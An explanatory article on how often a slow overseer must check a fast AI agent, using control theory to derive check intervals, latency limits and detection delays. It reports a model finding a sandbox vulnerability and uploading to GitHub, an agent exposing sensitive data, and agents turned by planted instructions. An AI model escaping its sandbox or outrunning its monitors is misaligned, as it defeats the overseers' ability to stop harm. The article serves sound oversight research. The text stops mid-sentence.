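# How often a slow overseer must check a fast-acting AI agent

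## The slow overseer, the fast agent and the loop between them

An AI agent is a model that works through a task one action at a time. It runs a command, gets the result and picks the next command. Agents often act faster than anyone can follow, so developers assign an *overseer*, a more capable model or a person, to review the work now and then and correct or stop the agent if needed. The overseer is slow and expensive. Between checks, the agent follows the last guidance it received, and its mistakes go uncorrected. In control theory, which is about keeping machines on course by measuring and correcting them, engineers have spent decades studying feedback that arrives only occasionally. They can work out precisely how far apart the checks can be for machines whose physics they can write down. How much of this applies to AI agents is less settled.

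In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini attempt 300 bug-fixing tasks from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark while the stronger GPT-5.2 checked its work every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps. At each check, GPT-5.2 read the bug report and the recent part of the agent's log, then added advice to the agent's context, the text a model reads before each action. GPT-5-mini had failed 155 of the tasks without monitoring. It solved 37 of these with a check every 3 steps and 22 with a check every 15. It might have solved some of them on a second try without a monitor, so the difference between the two results is more informative than either result alone. On the 145 tasks it had already solved alone, it succeeded at least 128 times at every interval. For these tasks, frequent checks mostly increased the number of tokens used (the word fragments that models read and write), from 0.30 million with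 the sparsest checks to 0.45 million.

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in daily use at Meta, where they found misbehaviour such as ignored instructions, loops and botched tool calls in about 29% of some 43,000 sessions. In Cadence the agent waits while the overseer reads, whereas the agent at Meta keeps working. The system there calls the overseer after a fixed number of steps and adds the advice to the agent's context whenever it is ready. Waiting slows the agent, but without it the advice is based on a log that is out of date by the time the advice arrives.

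The overseer can be a model smaller than the agent, or a human developer. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), a small critic model reads a larger coding agent's log every 5 or 10 steps. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), which covers developers, starts from Thomas Sheridan's framework for people supervising autopilots and industrial robots, in which the supervisor plans, teaches, monitors, intervenes and learns. Checking covers only the monitoring and intervening, so it is a fairly small part of what a human overseer does.

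Robots have the same problem on a much shorter timescale. In Figure's *Helix*, the control system of a humanoid robot, a vision-language model (one that takes in images as well as text) with 7 billion parameters updates its reading of the scene 7 to 9 times a second. A controller with 80 million parameters moves the arms and fingers 200 times a second, so it acts 22 to 29 times on each update. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) gives 5 to 10 updates a second as typical for the slow half of such systems. The robot's interval lasts only about an eighth of a second, but it is not far from the coding agent's when counted in agent steps. Designers also face the same trade-off. *UniFS* (2026) notes that large gaps between updates leave the robot's controller with outdated context, while small gaps use up the computation that the split should save.

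### Feedback that arrives now and then

Control engineers have names for the parts of this arrangement, which a ship can illustrate. A helmsman steers by compass on the heading that the navigator ordered. Once an hour the navigator works out where the ship is and orders a new heading. *Feedback* means measuring where the ship is and using the result to correct its course. The *state* is everything one must know now to predict what comes next, here the ship's position, speed and heading. A *disturbance* is any push that nobody ordered, such as the current. *Sampling* means measuring at separate moments instead of all the time. Between measurements the helmsman *holds* the last heading, which engineers call a zero-order hold.

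*Stability* means that deviations from the intended course stay bounded or shrink. Hourly corrections bring the ship back after it wanders a little off its line. Without them, the current carries it further off every hour, however well the helmsman steers, because the compass does not register sideways drift. Similarly, a coding agent can respond sensibly to the output of every command while repairing the wrong file, because nothing in that output reveals the mistake.

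In symbols, with time counted in agent steps, the loop is

x(t+1) = f( x(t), π(x(t), g) ) + d(t)

Here x(t) is the state at step t, and g is the guidance from the latest check to take effect. The agent's rule π turns the state and the guidance into an action, f is how the world responds to that action, and d(t) is the disturbance. The state changes at every step, but g stays the same until a check delivers new guidance.

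Three lengths of time describe a checking schedule. The *interval* runs from the start of one check to the start of the next. *Overseer latency* runs from the start of a check until its result takes effect. *Staleness* is the age of the information behind the current guidance. If the agent keeps working during a check, staleness equals the latency when the guidance takes effect, then grows by one with every step until the next guidance takes effect.

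The effect of slow oversight also depends on whether the agent holds an instruction or an action between updates. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a driving model with 7 billion parameters that takes 89 milliseconds to produce a command, in a simulator that needs one every 50. That model therefore repeats its previous command on every other tick. In the paper's design, the large model updates its reading of the scene once every four ticks, while a small network uses the current camera frame to issue a new steering command on every tick. To separate the effect of fresh commands from the quality of the new network, the researchers also ran the small network with repeated commands. Compared with that version, fresh commands raised route completion from 82% to 94% and cut red-light violations from 10.4 to 6.9 per kilometre. The overall driving score, which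 also counts infractions, did not improve, and the repeated-command figures come from a single run. The result still fits the ship example, in that holding an instruction does less harm than holding an action because the agent can keep reacting to what it sees.

### An overseer's faults as network faults

Networked control is the part of control theory in which sensors, controllers and motors exchange messages over a network that delays some and loses others. In their survey of the field, *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) argue that calling a language model occasionally causes much the same problems. Their loop is the one above in continuous time, with the language model as a slow supervisor that sets the parameters of a fast controller. The correspondence is as follows.

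| At the overseer | In networked control | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The model takes time to answer | Delay | New guidance rests on an old state |
| A call fails or times out | Lost packet | The previous guidance stays in force |
| The model gives a plausible wrong answer | Disturbance | The agent follows bad guidance until a later check |
| Calls come at irregular times | Irregular sampling | Some uncorrected stretches last longer than others |
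| The answer consists of discrete tokens | Quantization (rounding to fixed levels) | Guidance can take only certain values |

Engineers have standard ways to bound the effect of a delay and to model random packet losses. The theory of irregular sampling leads to triggers, which are rules that call the overseer when a measured condition is met.

After a failed call, the agent runs for another interval on old guidance, which may still be good. A wrong answer replaces good guidance with bad, and it looks like any other answer. Du and Chan therefore treat hallucination, a model's confident but ungrounded output, as a disturbance to the system rather than a lost packet.

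From there they sketch a conditional argument for stability, which treats the overseer's guidance as the ideal guidance plus an error δ. The argument makes three assumptions. First, large errors are rare, in the sense that the probability of an error bigger than ε is at most β(ε) for some known function β. Second, the action depends smoothly on the guidance, so an error of size δ changes the action by at most a constant times δ. Third, with ideal guidance the loop is *input-to-state stable*, meaning that a bounded push produces only a bounded deviation and the effect of a bad starting point fades. Under these assumptions, the overseer's errors act as mostly bounded pushes, and the system settles into a band around its intended course. The band widens with larger errors and longer intervals between calls.

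Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", and each application has to supply its own assumptions, which are demanding. They say hallucination is not yet a bounded disturbance, because a language model stays confident when it is wrong and nobody can read its true error rate off its output probabilities. They also report that stability proofs for systems with a language model in the loop are almost entirely absent. Their conclusion that classical control tools "transfer directly" therefore seems too strong, since the tools transfer only once someone has bounded the error, which in general nobody has done.

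The designs that the survey favours place the language model above a conventional controller with its own stability guarantees. In a coding agent the fast part is also a language model, so the assumption that the loop would be stable under ideal guidance is unproven. Some robots are also moving from conventional controllers to neural networks. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a balance layer that runs 1,000 times a second beneath the other two. This layer is a neural network with 10 million parameters, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

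### No agreed state and no agreed distance

Stability is defined by distance from the intended course, which is measured in metres for a ship but has no obvious measure for a coding agent. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, take the state to be the agent's whole context window plus any persistent memory. They call a run stable if its expected distance from the set of goal-consistent states never increases. But they specify the distance only as "an appropriate task-specific distance measure", and the same run can be stable under one reasonable measure and unstable under another. For example, an agent that deletes half a module to rewrite it moves away from the goal if progress is measured by passing tests, but towards it if progress is measured by completed items of a sensible plan.

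*Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) explains why the theorems themselves do not apply to language-model loops. The state of such a loop is text. Researchers can convert the text into vectors, called embeddings, and measure the distances between them, but an embedding is only a projection made afterwards. Classical stability theorems also require smoothness conditions that nobody can verify for a prompted model. Tacheny did find a pattern in the embeddings. When a model repeatedly paraphrased a text, the outputs settled into one region, but when the same model repeatedly negated it, they kept wandering. So the instruction can determine whether a loop settles, and embeddings can show whether it has. But embeddings are a poor guide to how close a program is to working, because a patch with one wrong character can lie very close to the correct patch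 and fail every test.

Researchers who do write down stability conditions for agents tend to add similar caveats. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) sets up a Lyapunov function, the standard measure of distance in stability proofs, but acknowledges doing so without access to the true state space of a deployed system or the rule by which the system moves from one state to the next. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists among its limitations that the bounds it assumes may be hard to verify for language models, and that it does not model errors in interpreting language.

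For these reasons, a guaranteed *maximum interval*, the longest interval at which stability is still certain, can't be taken directly from a control textbook. Calculations of time and cost are less affected because they don't need a state vector. One can describe an agent only by whether it is on course, then work out how long a wrong course lasts, when a correction arrives and what both cost.

### A coding agent in numbers

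An invented coding agent with round numbers makes the trade-offs concrete.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Time per agent step | 2 seconds |
| Overseer latency | 10 steps (20 seconds) |
| Cost ratio (cost of one check divided by cost of one agent step) | 20 |
| Chance of going wrong | 0.001 per step |
| Cost of each step spent wrong | 4 agent steps |
| Escape time (from the start of a harmful course until nobody can prevent the harm) | 60 steps (2 minutes) |

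The agent keeps working while the overseer reads. Once it goes wrong, it stays wrong until a correction takes effect. The overseer always notices if the agent went wrong before the check started, and its guidance always corrects the agent. Both assumptions favor the overseer. The agent works for an average of 1,000 steps, a little over half an hour, before it goes wrong. Over a 500-step task, it has about a 39% chance of going wrong at least once.

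Suppose the overseer follows a *fixed schedule*, starting a check every 30 steps from step 0, and the agent goes wrong at step 5. The first check reads a log that ends at step 0, so the overseer returns an approval at step 10. The next check starts at step 30, and its correction takes effect at step 40. The first approval stays in force until then, by which point the information behind it is 40 steps old. The agent has spent 35 steps on the wrong course, a loss equivalent to 140 agent steps, or seven checks. The harm would have become irreversible after another 25 steps.

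These numbers are invented, but some real figures can be compared with them. A chance of 0.001 per step would produce the 29% of faulty sessions that Nanda and colleagues found at Meta if sessions ran to about 340 steps. Shorter sessions would imply a higher rate, although the agent could surely have recovered from some of those faults alone. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of monitoring its models during training and evaluation at roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors. The invented agent's overseer would use the same share if it checked once every 100 steps, whereas OpenAI runs detectors that need little compute at every token, and these trigger investigators that need more when something looks wrong.

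The example differs from practice most in its latency. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At 2 seconds a step, each half hour is 900 steps, fifteen times the escape time of the invented agent. A latency of 10 steps is plausible only for a model that can correct the agent without asking anyone.

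## How long an agent can run before correction stops working

A late correction lets a mistake last longer but still ends it. If checks are too far apart, however, corrections can stop working, and each one leaves the system further off course than it was at the previous check. The maximum interval is the limit below which this can't happen. For the simplest unstable system, a few lines of algebra give it exactly.

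### A deviation that feeds on itself

Let x be the deviation from the intended course. Without correction it grows in proportion to its own size, at a rate a, as a debt grows with compound interest. It doubles every (ln 2)/a, or about 0.69/a. At each check the overseer measures x and orders a push in the opposite direction, K times the measured deviation. The push then stays the same until the next check:

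dx/dt = a·x(t) − K·x(last check)

An overseer that watched continuously would only need K to be greater than a. With a check every h units of time, solving the equation over one interval gives

x(next check) = m · x(last check), where m = [K − (K − a)·e^(ah)] / a

The deviation shrinks from check to check if m lies between −1 and 1. When K is greater than a, m is always below 1, so the only way to fail is for m to fall below −1. Setting m equal to −1 and solving for h gives the maximum interval:

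h < (1/a) · ln( (K + a) / (K − a) )

When a = 1, the limit is ln 3 (about 1.10) for K = 2 and ln(5/3) (about 0.51) for K = 4. If K = 2 and the deviation x starts at 1, a check every ln 2 (about 0.69) lets the push cancel the deviation exactly by the next check. With a check every 1.0, the push overshoots to −0.72, the next one brings x back to 0.52, and the swings die out. With a check every 1.2, x goes to −1.32, then to 1.74, and the swings keep growing.

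Stronger corrections need more frequent checks because the push stays constant between checks, even as the deviation shrinks. A push of strength 4 cancels the deviation after 0.29 time units, then drives the system off course in the opposite direction until the next check. The formula is therefore mainly a limit on overcorrection. With K = 2, the interval between checks has a limit of 1.0 even when a is zero, meaning an uncorrected deviation would not grow.

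Weak corrections allow long intervals, but they leave a larger error when a constant disturbance d also acts on the system. The system then settles at a distance d/(K − a) from its course, whatever the interval.

| Correction strength K (with a = 1) | Maximum interval | Lasting deviation under a constant disturbance d |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.04 | 10d |
| 2 | 1.10 | d |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.33d |

The weak correction is also hard to get right. With a check every 3 units of time, K has to lie between 1 and about 1.105, so the overseer must know the growth rate to within about 10%.

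Some guidance to a coding agent works like this push. An overseer says to write more tests, and the agent keeps writing tests long after it has enough. Other guidance has an end point built in, such as "add tests until the parser is covered", and then overshoot is not the problem. What matters is how much of the deviation the check leaves behind. If each check promptly removes all but a fraction r, the deviation shrinks overall as long as

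h < (1/a) · ln(1/r)

A check that removes 90% of the deviation allows an interval of 2.3/a, a little over three doublings, while one that removes half allows only one doubling. This version probably fits a coding agent better than the first, but it has the same weakness, which is that somebody has to know a.

### What latency does to the limit

With latency, the previous push stays in effect for a while after each check starts, so the calculation involves the last two measurements instead of one. For a = 1, K = 2 and perfectly regular checks, the limits are as follows.

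| Overseer latency | Maximum interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 1.58 |
| 0.2 | 1.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 |

A latency of 0.3 cuts the limit by 40%, but a latency of 0.1 unexpectedly allows a longer interval than no latency does. At long intervals the deviation changes sign at every check, so the previous correction briefly counteracts the coming overshoot. Relying on this effect would be unwise because it depends on exact timing and disappears as latency grows.

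In Du and Chan's model of a language model in a control loop, successive calls start at least one latency apart, so the interval can't be shorter than the latency. This leaves no workable interval when the latency exceeds ln(1 + a/K)/a, which is about 0.41 for K = 2 and 0.22 for K = 4. The table stops at 0.4 for this reason. An overseer slower than the limit can't check more often, so it has to correct more gently.

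Suppose the errors of the invented coding agent doubled every 30 steps, and its overseer corrected them with K equal to twice the growth rate. The maximum interval would be 47 steps with an instant overseer and 38 steps with the example's latency of 10. If latency exceeded 17 steps, about 35 seconds, no schedule would work. An overseer that needed the half hour OpenAI allows for raising an alert could not control errors of this kind, because they would double 30 times before it responded.

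### Larger and nonlinear systems

Real machines have many state variables, which affect one another. *Recent developments on the stability of systems with aperiodic sampling* (Hetel, Fiter and colleagues, 2017) surveys ways to find the maximum interval for them. If the system is linear, a matrix replaces the number m, and with regular checks, correction works exactly when all of the matrix's eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches its own special directions) have size below 1. For nonlinear systems, engineers can rarely find the exact maximum. Theorems show that some safe interval exists if continuous feedback would make deviations die out exponentially and the system responds smoothly, but they don't give its length. To get a number, engineers use one of several approaches, which usually give a safe underestimate.

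One way to find the longest safe interval between checks is to treat occasional feedback as delayed feedback, with staleness as the delay. The engineer then constructs a *Lyapunov–Krasovskii functional*, a measure of deviation that covers the recent past as well as the present, and shows that it always falls. For linear systems, a computer can do the search, raising the interval until the proof fails. The result depends on the functional and the approximations used, so a failed proof doesn't mean that the system is unstable. The proof can allow longer intervals if it uses the fact that, latency aside, the delay drops to zero at every check. In the simple example with K = 2, the system is unstable if its information is always more than 0.60 old, but it remains stable with checks up to 1.10 apart, because its information is less than 0.60 old most of the time.

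A second approach treats the loop as a *hybrid system*, which flows smoothly between checks and jumps at each one. Dragan Nešić and Andrew Teel, later with Daniele Carnevale, used this view to bound what they call the maximum allowable transfer interval, the longest gap between transmissions at which a networked system is still certain to be stable. The version that Hetel and colleagues give needs two numbers. L is how fast the mismatch between the held information and the truth grows by itself, and γ is how strongly that mismatch disturbs the rest of the loop. When γ is greater than L, the bound is

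T = arctan(s) / (L·s), where s = √(γ²/L² − 1)

and when the two are equal, it is 1/L. For the simple system with a = 1 and K = 2, the most straightforward choice of distance measures makes L and γ both 2, so the guarantee covers intervals up to 0.5. The true limit is 1.10. Losing more than half of the permissible interval is the price of a method that also works when nobody can solve the equations.

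The input-output view splits the loop into an ideal part, which always has current information, and an error that acts on it as a disturbance. *Improved stability conditions for systems under aperiodic sampling* (Wildhagen, Berberich and colleagues, 2021) applies this view to systems that move in discrete steps. The error is the sum of all the changes since the last check, so its size relative to the individual changes has a limit that depends only on the interval between checks. With a check every 30 steps, the error can be up to about 19 times as large as the step-by-step changes, compared with 21 under an earlier, looser estimate. In the simplest form of the argument, the loop is stable if the ideal part shrinks a disturbance by more than that factor. For long intervals, the factor grows in proportion to the interval, so with half as many checks the ideal part must shrink disturbances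 about twice as much to meet this condition.

All of these methods rest on the assumption, still unproven for coding agents, that the loop is stable under ideal guidance.

### Why irregular checks can destabilise a stable system

In the simple system, irregular timing does no harm as long as every interval stays safely below the limit, because a product of numbers smaller than 1 is smaller still. The same isn't true of products of matrices. Hetel and colleagues give an example with two state variables that is stable when checked every 0.18 or every 0.54 time units, but unstable when the two intervals alternate.

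If every interval is short, the deviation shrinks in the long run to about 78% of its size per check, and if every interval is long, to about 71%. But each interval's matrix also temporarily stretches deviations in some directions. Repeating the same interval turns a stretched deviation into a direction that shrinks. When the intervals alternate, one matrix turns the deviation into a direction that the other stretches, so the deviation grows indefinitely, by about half a percent over each pair of checks.

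The long interval in this example is three times the short one, so an overseer scheduled to check every 0.18 would produce this pattern if its calls repeatedly succeeded twice and then failed twice. Testing the schedule only at its normal interval and at its longest interval would miss the problem. Irregularity can also help. In the survey's second example, intervals of 2.126 and 3.950 are each unstable alone but stable when they alternate. In practice, calls time out unpredictably, so a useful guarantee must cover every sequence of intervals in which no interval exceeds some maximum. The methods above can all provide such a guarantee.

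### Estimating the limit from logs

Without a model of the system, engineers can sometimes get the limit from recordings. The method in *Data-driven analysis and controller design for discrete-time systems under aperiodic sampling* (Wildhagen, Berberich and colleagues, 2021) starts from one noisy record of a system's states and inputs. It searches for a proof of stability that holds for every system that could have produced that record, given a known bound on the noise, and tries longer intervals until it can't find one. One of its two versions needs less computation and copes well with noisy data, while the other can give tighter limits when the data are rich.

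This method requires a linear system whose full state has been measured at every step. A coding agent meets neither condition because its state is text, so the method doesn't apply to it, even though developers have plenty of logs and could collect more. Developers can still borrow the method's aim of finding a checking schedule that works for every agent consistent with the logs, not just for the average one.

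### How much a check has to tell the agent

So far we have assumed that the overseer measures the deviation exactly, but an overseer may return only a few words, or only approval or rejection. In the early 2000s, Girish Nair and Robin Evans, and separately Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, established the *data-rate theorem* for linear systems. It shows that no method of correction can work unless the overseer returns information faster than uncertainty grows.

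The argument for one variable is short. Suppose that after a check the deviation lies somewhere in a range of width w. By the next check the range has grown to w·e^(ah). A message of b bits can pick out one of 2^b parts of the range, so it narrows the range by a factor of 2^b at most. The uncertainty stays bounded only if the narrowing beats the growth:

h < b · (ln 2) / a

A yes/no verdict carries one bit, so the interval between checks must be shorter than (ln 2)/a, the time a deviation takes to double. In the simple system with a = 1, this is 0.69. The limit of 1.10 for K = 2 is longer only because that overseer reports an exact measurement, which is equivalent to unlimited bits. The earlier formula for a check that leaves a fraction r of the deviation gives the same one-bit limit when r = 1/2, since one bit can at best halve the range of possible deviations. If deviations grow in several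 directions, the checks must supply enough bits to offset the sum of the growth rates.

A yes-or-no verdict carries a full bit of information only if both answers are equally likely. An overseer who checked the hypothetical coding agent every 30 steps would find that it had newly gone wrong in about 3% of intervals. Such a verdict carries about 0.19 bits on average, so the overseer would need more than five checks per doubling time to keep up with exponential growth. Errors reduce the information further, and a verdict that is wrong 10% of the time, whichever answer is correct, carries at most 0.53 bits. This is a fairly strong argument for having the overseer say what is wrong instead of only whether something is. A choice among eight equally likely diagnoses carries three bits, which is enough for three doublings. A paragraph of advice can contain far more, though only the information relevant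 to the deviation counts.

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, proves a theorem that looks similar and answers a different question. An agent handles a stream of independent tasks, and an overseer reviews a fraction B of them. Unreviewed work is wrong with probability ε₀ and reviewed work with a smaller probability ε₁. Writing H(ε) for the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability ε, the capacity of the arrangement is

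C(B) = (1 − B)·[1 − H(ε₀)] + B·[1 − H(ε₁)]

Azevedo gives an example in which an agent is right 80% of the time and a reviewer catches 70% of its errors. With those values, capacity is 0.28 bits per task with no review, 0.48 with half the work reviewed and 0.67 with all of it. Capacity rises linearly with the share of work reviewed. Unlike the data-rate theorem, this capacity theorem has no critical rate of review below which errors grow without limit, because it assumes that a mistake on one task has no effect on the next. It suits an overseer who samples a queue of unrelated tickets. The data-rate theorem is the closer model for an agent whose steps build on one another, provided that its errors do compound. The capacity theorem also assumes that someone can encode the tasks with enough redundancy to recover from errors, as a phone does with a noisy signal, and few workflows are set up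 this way.

### Has anyone measured the growth rate?

Calculating any of these limits requires a value for a. To measure one for a language-model agent, researchers could start two runs from the same state, put a small error into one, and track the distance between them at each step. If the logarithm of the distance rises in a straight line before levelling off, the slope of that line is the growth rate, which physicists call a *Lyapunov exponent*. An overseer, though, cares about how far the agent is from a correct state of the task, since two runs can differ in nearly every word and both succeed.

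Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, reviews about 200 papers and lists this exponent among the open problems for text generation. A positive value would mean that an early error grows exponentially with the number of tokens, but no one has measured it. *Chaos in reason* (2026) tracks the internal states of models as they work through a problem and finds that nearby runs stay close together until the model picks a different token in one of them, and then separate quickly. These jumps suggest that the process is very sensitive to small changes, but they also prevent a reliable estimate of the exponent.

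Two other papers report related results but do not measure the rate at which runs diverge. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran the same agents repeatedly on the same coding tasks. Two runs of DeepSWE-preview typically differed by the fifth token with ordinary random sampling, and by the 56th even with the randomness turned off. In one case an early difference led to a different first tool call, and only one of the two runs solved the task. These experiments show how soon runs first differ, but not how fast they diverge afterwards or how often the difference matters. *Limited Reasoning Space* (2026) estimates the exponent indirectly, from how widely a model spreads its attention over its context. The estimate is only as good as its assumption that the relation between the two is roughly linear near the model's usual operating point.

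Song and Cai (2026), in *World Model Science*, measured error directly by comparing, at each step, the state of the world implied by an agent's log with the true state, including task progress, constraints and the current plan. In a controlled puzzle, they varied the dependency depth, which is roughly how many layers of earlier results a step rests on. At depth one, an exponential curve fit the growth of error better than a power law in about 87% of the paired runs. At depth two, the power law fit better in 67%, and it continued to fit better at every greater depth they tested. The growth levelled off in all cases.

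This is evidence against using a single growth rate for long tasks, where steps usually depend on many earlier ones, but it isn't conclusive. The puzzle is artificial, and some of the levelling off comes from the measure itself. Song and Cai put the components of the state on normalised scales, so the measured error has an upper limit. In a real repository, the damage can keep growing as the agent adds files that someone will have to delete.

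Their results on other tasks are probably more useful for setting a schedule. In a simulated household, agents quickly abandoned wrong beliefs without outside help, but they often abandoned correct ones too. In a set of general-assistant tasks, agents kept taking valid actions after losing track of the overall state, especially when drawing intermediate conclusions. In a simulated retail job, errors came in bursts that independent mistakes could not explain. A model in which the agent switches between two conditions, and tends to stay in its current one, explained more of the bursts. This resembles the invented coding agent, which is either on course or off it.

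### When error doesn't grow exponentially

If errors fade on their own, as some did in the household tasks, the system is stable without an overseer, and checks only speed up recovery. If error grows at a constant speed v, there is again no maximum interval, provided each check promptly removes part of the deviation. When each check leaves a fraction r of the deviation, the deviation just before a check settles at v·h/(1 − r), which is bounded for any interval h but grows in proportion to it. Power-law growth behaves much the same way when each check brings the agent nearly back to its course, except that doubling the interval may multiply the deviation by four or eight instead of two. Guidance that acts as a constant push can still overshoot under any growth law.

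The limit then has to come from how much error is tolerable. Azevedo gives a formula of this kind for a workflow whose quality drifts steadily downwards:

time without intervention = (quality now − lowest acceptable quality) / drift per unit of time

In a reconstructed software-delivery workflow, the margin was 0.064 and the drift 0.012 per unit of time, so the workflow could run for about 5.3 units before someone had to step in. In Azevedo's simulations, halving the drift doubled the time, as the formula predicts, but the formula overestimated the times by about 20%. The simulator used the same assumptions as the formula, so real workflows could differ by more. A team can estimate the margin and the drift from its records if those records include the quality of the agent's work before anyone corrects it.

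The invented coding agent's loss grows linearly by construction, because each step off course adds the same four steps to it. The overhead of checking and the agent's escape time of 60 steps limit the interval between its checks, but stability does not.

A developer could test whether damage grows linearly or exponentially in a real agent by planting a known error in a number of runs and letting the agent continue for 10, 20, 40 or 80 steps before the overseer steps in. The number of steps needed to repair the damage serves as the distance, so the developer doesn't have to define one for text. Suppose the repair takes 5 steps after a delay of 10. If growth is linear, it will take 10 steps after a delay of 20, 20 after 40 and 40 after 80. If growth is exponential and starts at the same pace, it will take 10 steps after 20, 40 after 40 and 640 after 80. Such an agent needs a check that repairs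 at least half the damage every 10 steps.

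## Checking in time to prevent irreversible harm

Counting the steps needed to repair damage only makes sense if the damage is repairable. No correction can restore a deleted database that had no backup, or unsend an email that a customer has already read. An overseer can keep an agent's ordinary mistakes small and still act too late to prevent irreversible harm. To prevent it, the overseer must notice the harmful course, decide what to do and halt the agent within the escape time.

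For the invented coding agent, the worst moment to go wrong is just after a check has started. The next check starts one interval later and takes effect after the overseer latency, so the schedule is fast enough only if

interval + latency ≤ escape time

With an escape time of 60 steps and a latency of 10, the interval can be at most 50 steps, or 100 seconds. On a fixed schedule, the information behind the overseer's guidance reaches a maximum age equal to the interval plus the latency. The rule therefore ensures that the agent never acts on information older than the escape time.

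If the interval were set using the average delay instead, many corrections would arrive too late. A harmful course starts, on average, halfway between two checks, so the average delay is half the interval plus the latency. This stays within 60 steps for intervals up to 100. But with a check every 100 steps, the half of harmful courses that start in the first half of the interval become irreversible before the correction arrives.

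### Response times in practice

OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks every job in which the company's researchers run a model. The system halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. The invented agent would take 17.5 steps in that time. Adding these to its overseer's 10 steps would reduce the longest permissible interval between checks from 50 steps to 32.

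Deciding takes longer. OpenAI allows half an hour to raise the alert and another half hour to rule out a false alarm. If a case used all of that time and then the 35 seconds, the agent would keep running for just over an hour.

In one real case, an overseer would also have had about an hour to step in. OpenAI reports that a long-running model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and then uploaded to GitHub. Earlier models had given up on the upload. An overseer who took the full hour to respond would probably have been too late.

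OpenAI responds to some alarms without deliberating first. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, the company trains its models without an internet connection, and a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet anyway.

Being able to halt an agent quickly doesn't help until somebody notices the problem. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March before anyone caught it. A faster halt would not have shortened those two hours by much.

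### How long detection takes

The rule for the invented agent assumes that the overseer can recognise a harmful course from one check. A weaker monitor may need many checks to gather enough evidence. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, calculate how long this takes. Both work at the Federal Reserve, and their paper is preliminary.

Their model describes an agent by two or three measures of risk. For a coding agent these might be how often it runs destructive operations, how far it strays beyond its task and how much access it has. Each measure fluctuates around a normal level and has a limit that it should not cross. At some hidden moment the agent may switch into a violating mode, for example after reading a malicious instruction planted in a web page. From then on, a steady drift pushes the measures towards their limits. If the distance to a limit is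 g and the drift has speed ν, the escape time is

T = g / ν

The monitors take a noisy reading every Δ units of time and raise an alarm once the accumulated evidence crosses a threshold. The expected detection delay is

E[D] = Δ · ( 1/2 + ln(1/α) / I )

Here α is the tolerance for false alarms, and I is the average evidence of the violation that one reading gives. The 1/2 is the average wait for the next reading, and the other term is the number of readings needed to be sure. Both are multiplied by the interval Δ, so halving Δ halves the delay.

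If a safeguard keeps blocking an agent's risky actions, the results look normal and contain no evidence of the attempts. Nagaraj and Lee therefore have their monitors read what the agent attempts, including the actions the safeguard blocks.

Oversight is fast enough if the detection delay plus the reaction time τ is less than T. Nagaraj and Lee call this the Nyquist condition, after the engineer Harry Nyquist, because sampling a fast signal too rarely loses it however precise each sample is. Solving for Δ gives an upper bound on the interval:

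Δ < min( dwell time, T − τ ) / ( 1/2 + ln(1/α) / I )

The dwell time is the average time the agent stays in the violating mode. It appears in the bound because an agent that misbehaves only briefly can do its damage before the monitors have enough evidence.

In one of the paper's examples, a trading agent drifts towards its borrowing limit and will reach it in 20 seconds. With I = 0.2 and α = 0.001, detection takes about 35 readings. At ten readings a second, that is 3.5 seconds, well within the 20 available. The bound requires a reading at least every 0.57 seconds, provided the violation lasts long enough. With a reading every 30 seconds, detection would take over 17 minutes.

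Their coding agent has an escape time of 100 seconds and a weaker monitor, with I = 0.1 and α = 0.01. The monitor needs about 47 readings, so the interval between them can't exceed 2.1 seconds. At the invented agent's pace, this monitor would have to check nearly every step, while an overseer that could recognise a bad course from a single reading could check every 50 steps.

The bound compares the escape time with the *average* detection delay, as the mistaken rule for the invented agent did. By Nagaraj and Lee's formula, at least half of the violations at the bound reach the limit before the overseer stops them, so the bound is not a safe setting. Nagaraj and Lee do say that the condition should hold "with margin". They also assume that an intervention removes the drift completely, so the real bound is tighter still.

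All the parameters are illustrative. The simulations confirm the algebra, but they use the same model, so they can't show that real agents behave this way. Nagaraj and Lee list the escape times and dwell times of actual agent failures among the open questions, so anyone who uses this formula to set a schedule today has to guess both.

### Repeated checks and repeated misses

Even a good overseer misses things. The results below assume that each check of the hypothetical agent has a 20% chance of missing a harmful course of action, that the misses are independent, and that the agent goes wrong just after a check has started.

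| Interval (steps) | Checks that come in time | Harmful courses that all of them miss |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 20% |
| 25 | 2 | 4% |
| 16 | 3 | 0.8% |

Intervals between these values can be poor choices. In the worst case, an overseer who checks every 30 steps gets only one chance to catch the problem, the same as one who checks every 50, because the second check starts at step 60, which is too late. The extra checks help only when the agent goes wrong later in the interval. Averaged over all the moments when the agent could go wrong, checking every 30 steps misses about 9% of harmful courses of action.

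Misses by a single overseer are unlikely to be independent, because the same model, with the same prompt and much the same log, will probably make the same misjudgement again. Suppose the overseer can't recognise 15% of harmful courses of action at all, and independently misses about 6% of the others at each check. One check then misses about 20% overall, two miss 15.3%, and three miss 15.0%. Tripling the number of checks therefore reduces the miss rate by only about five percentage points.

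Adding overseers has a similar limit if they share their errors. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, averaging the readings of N monitors leaves an error variance of
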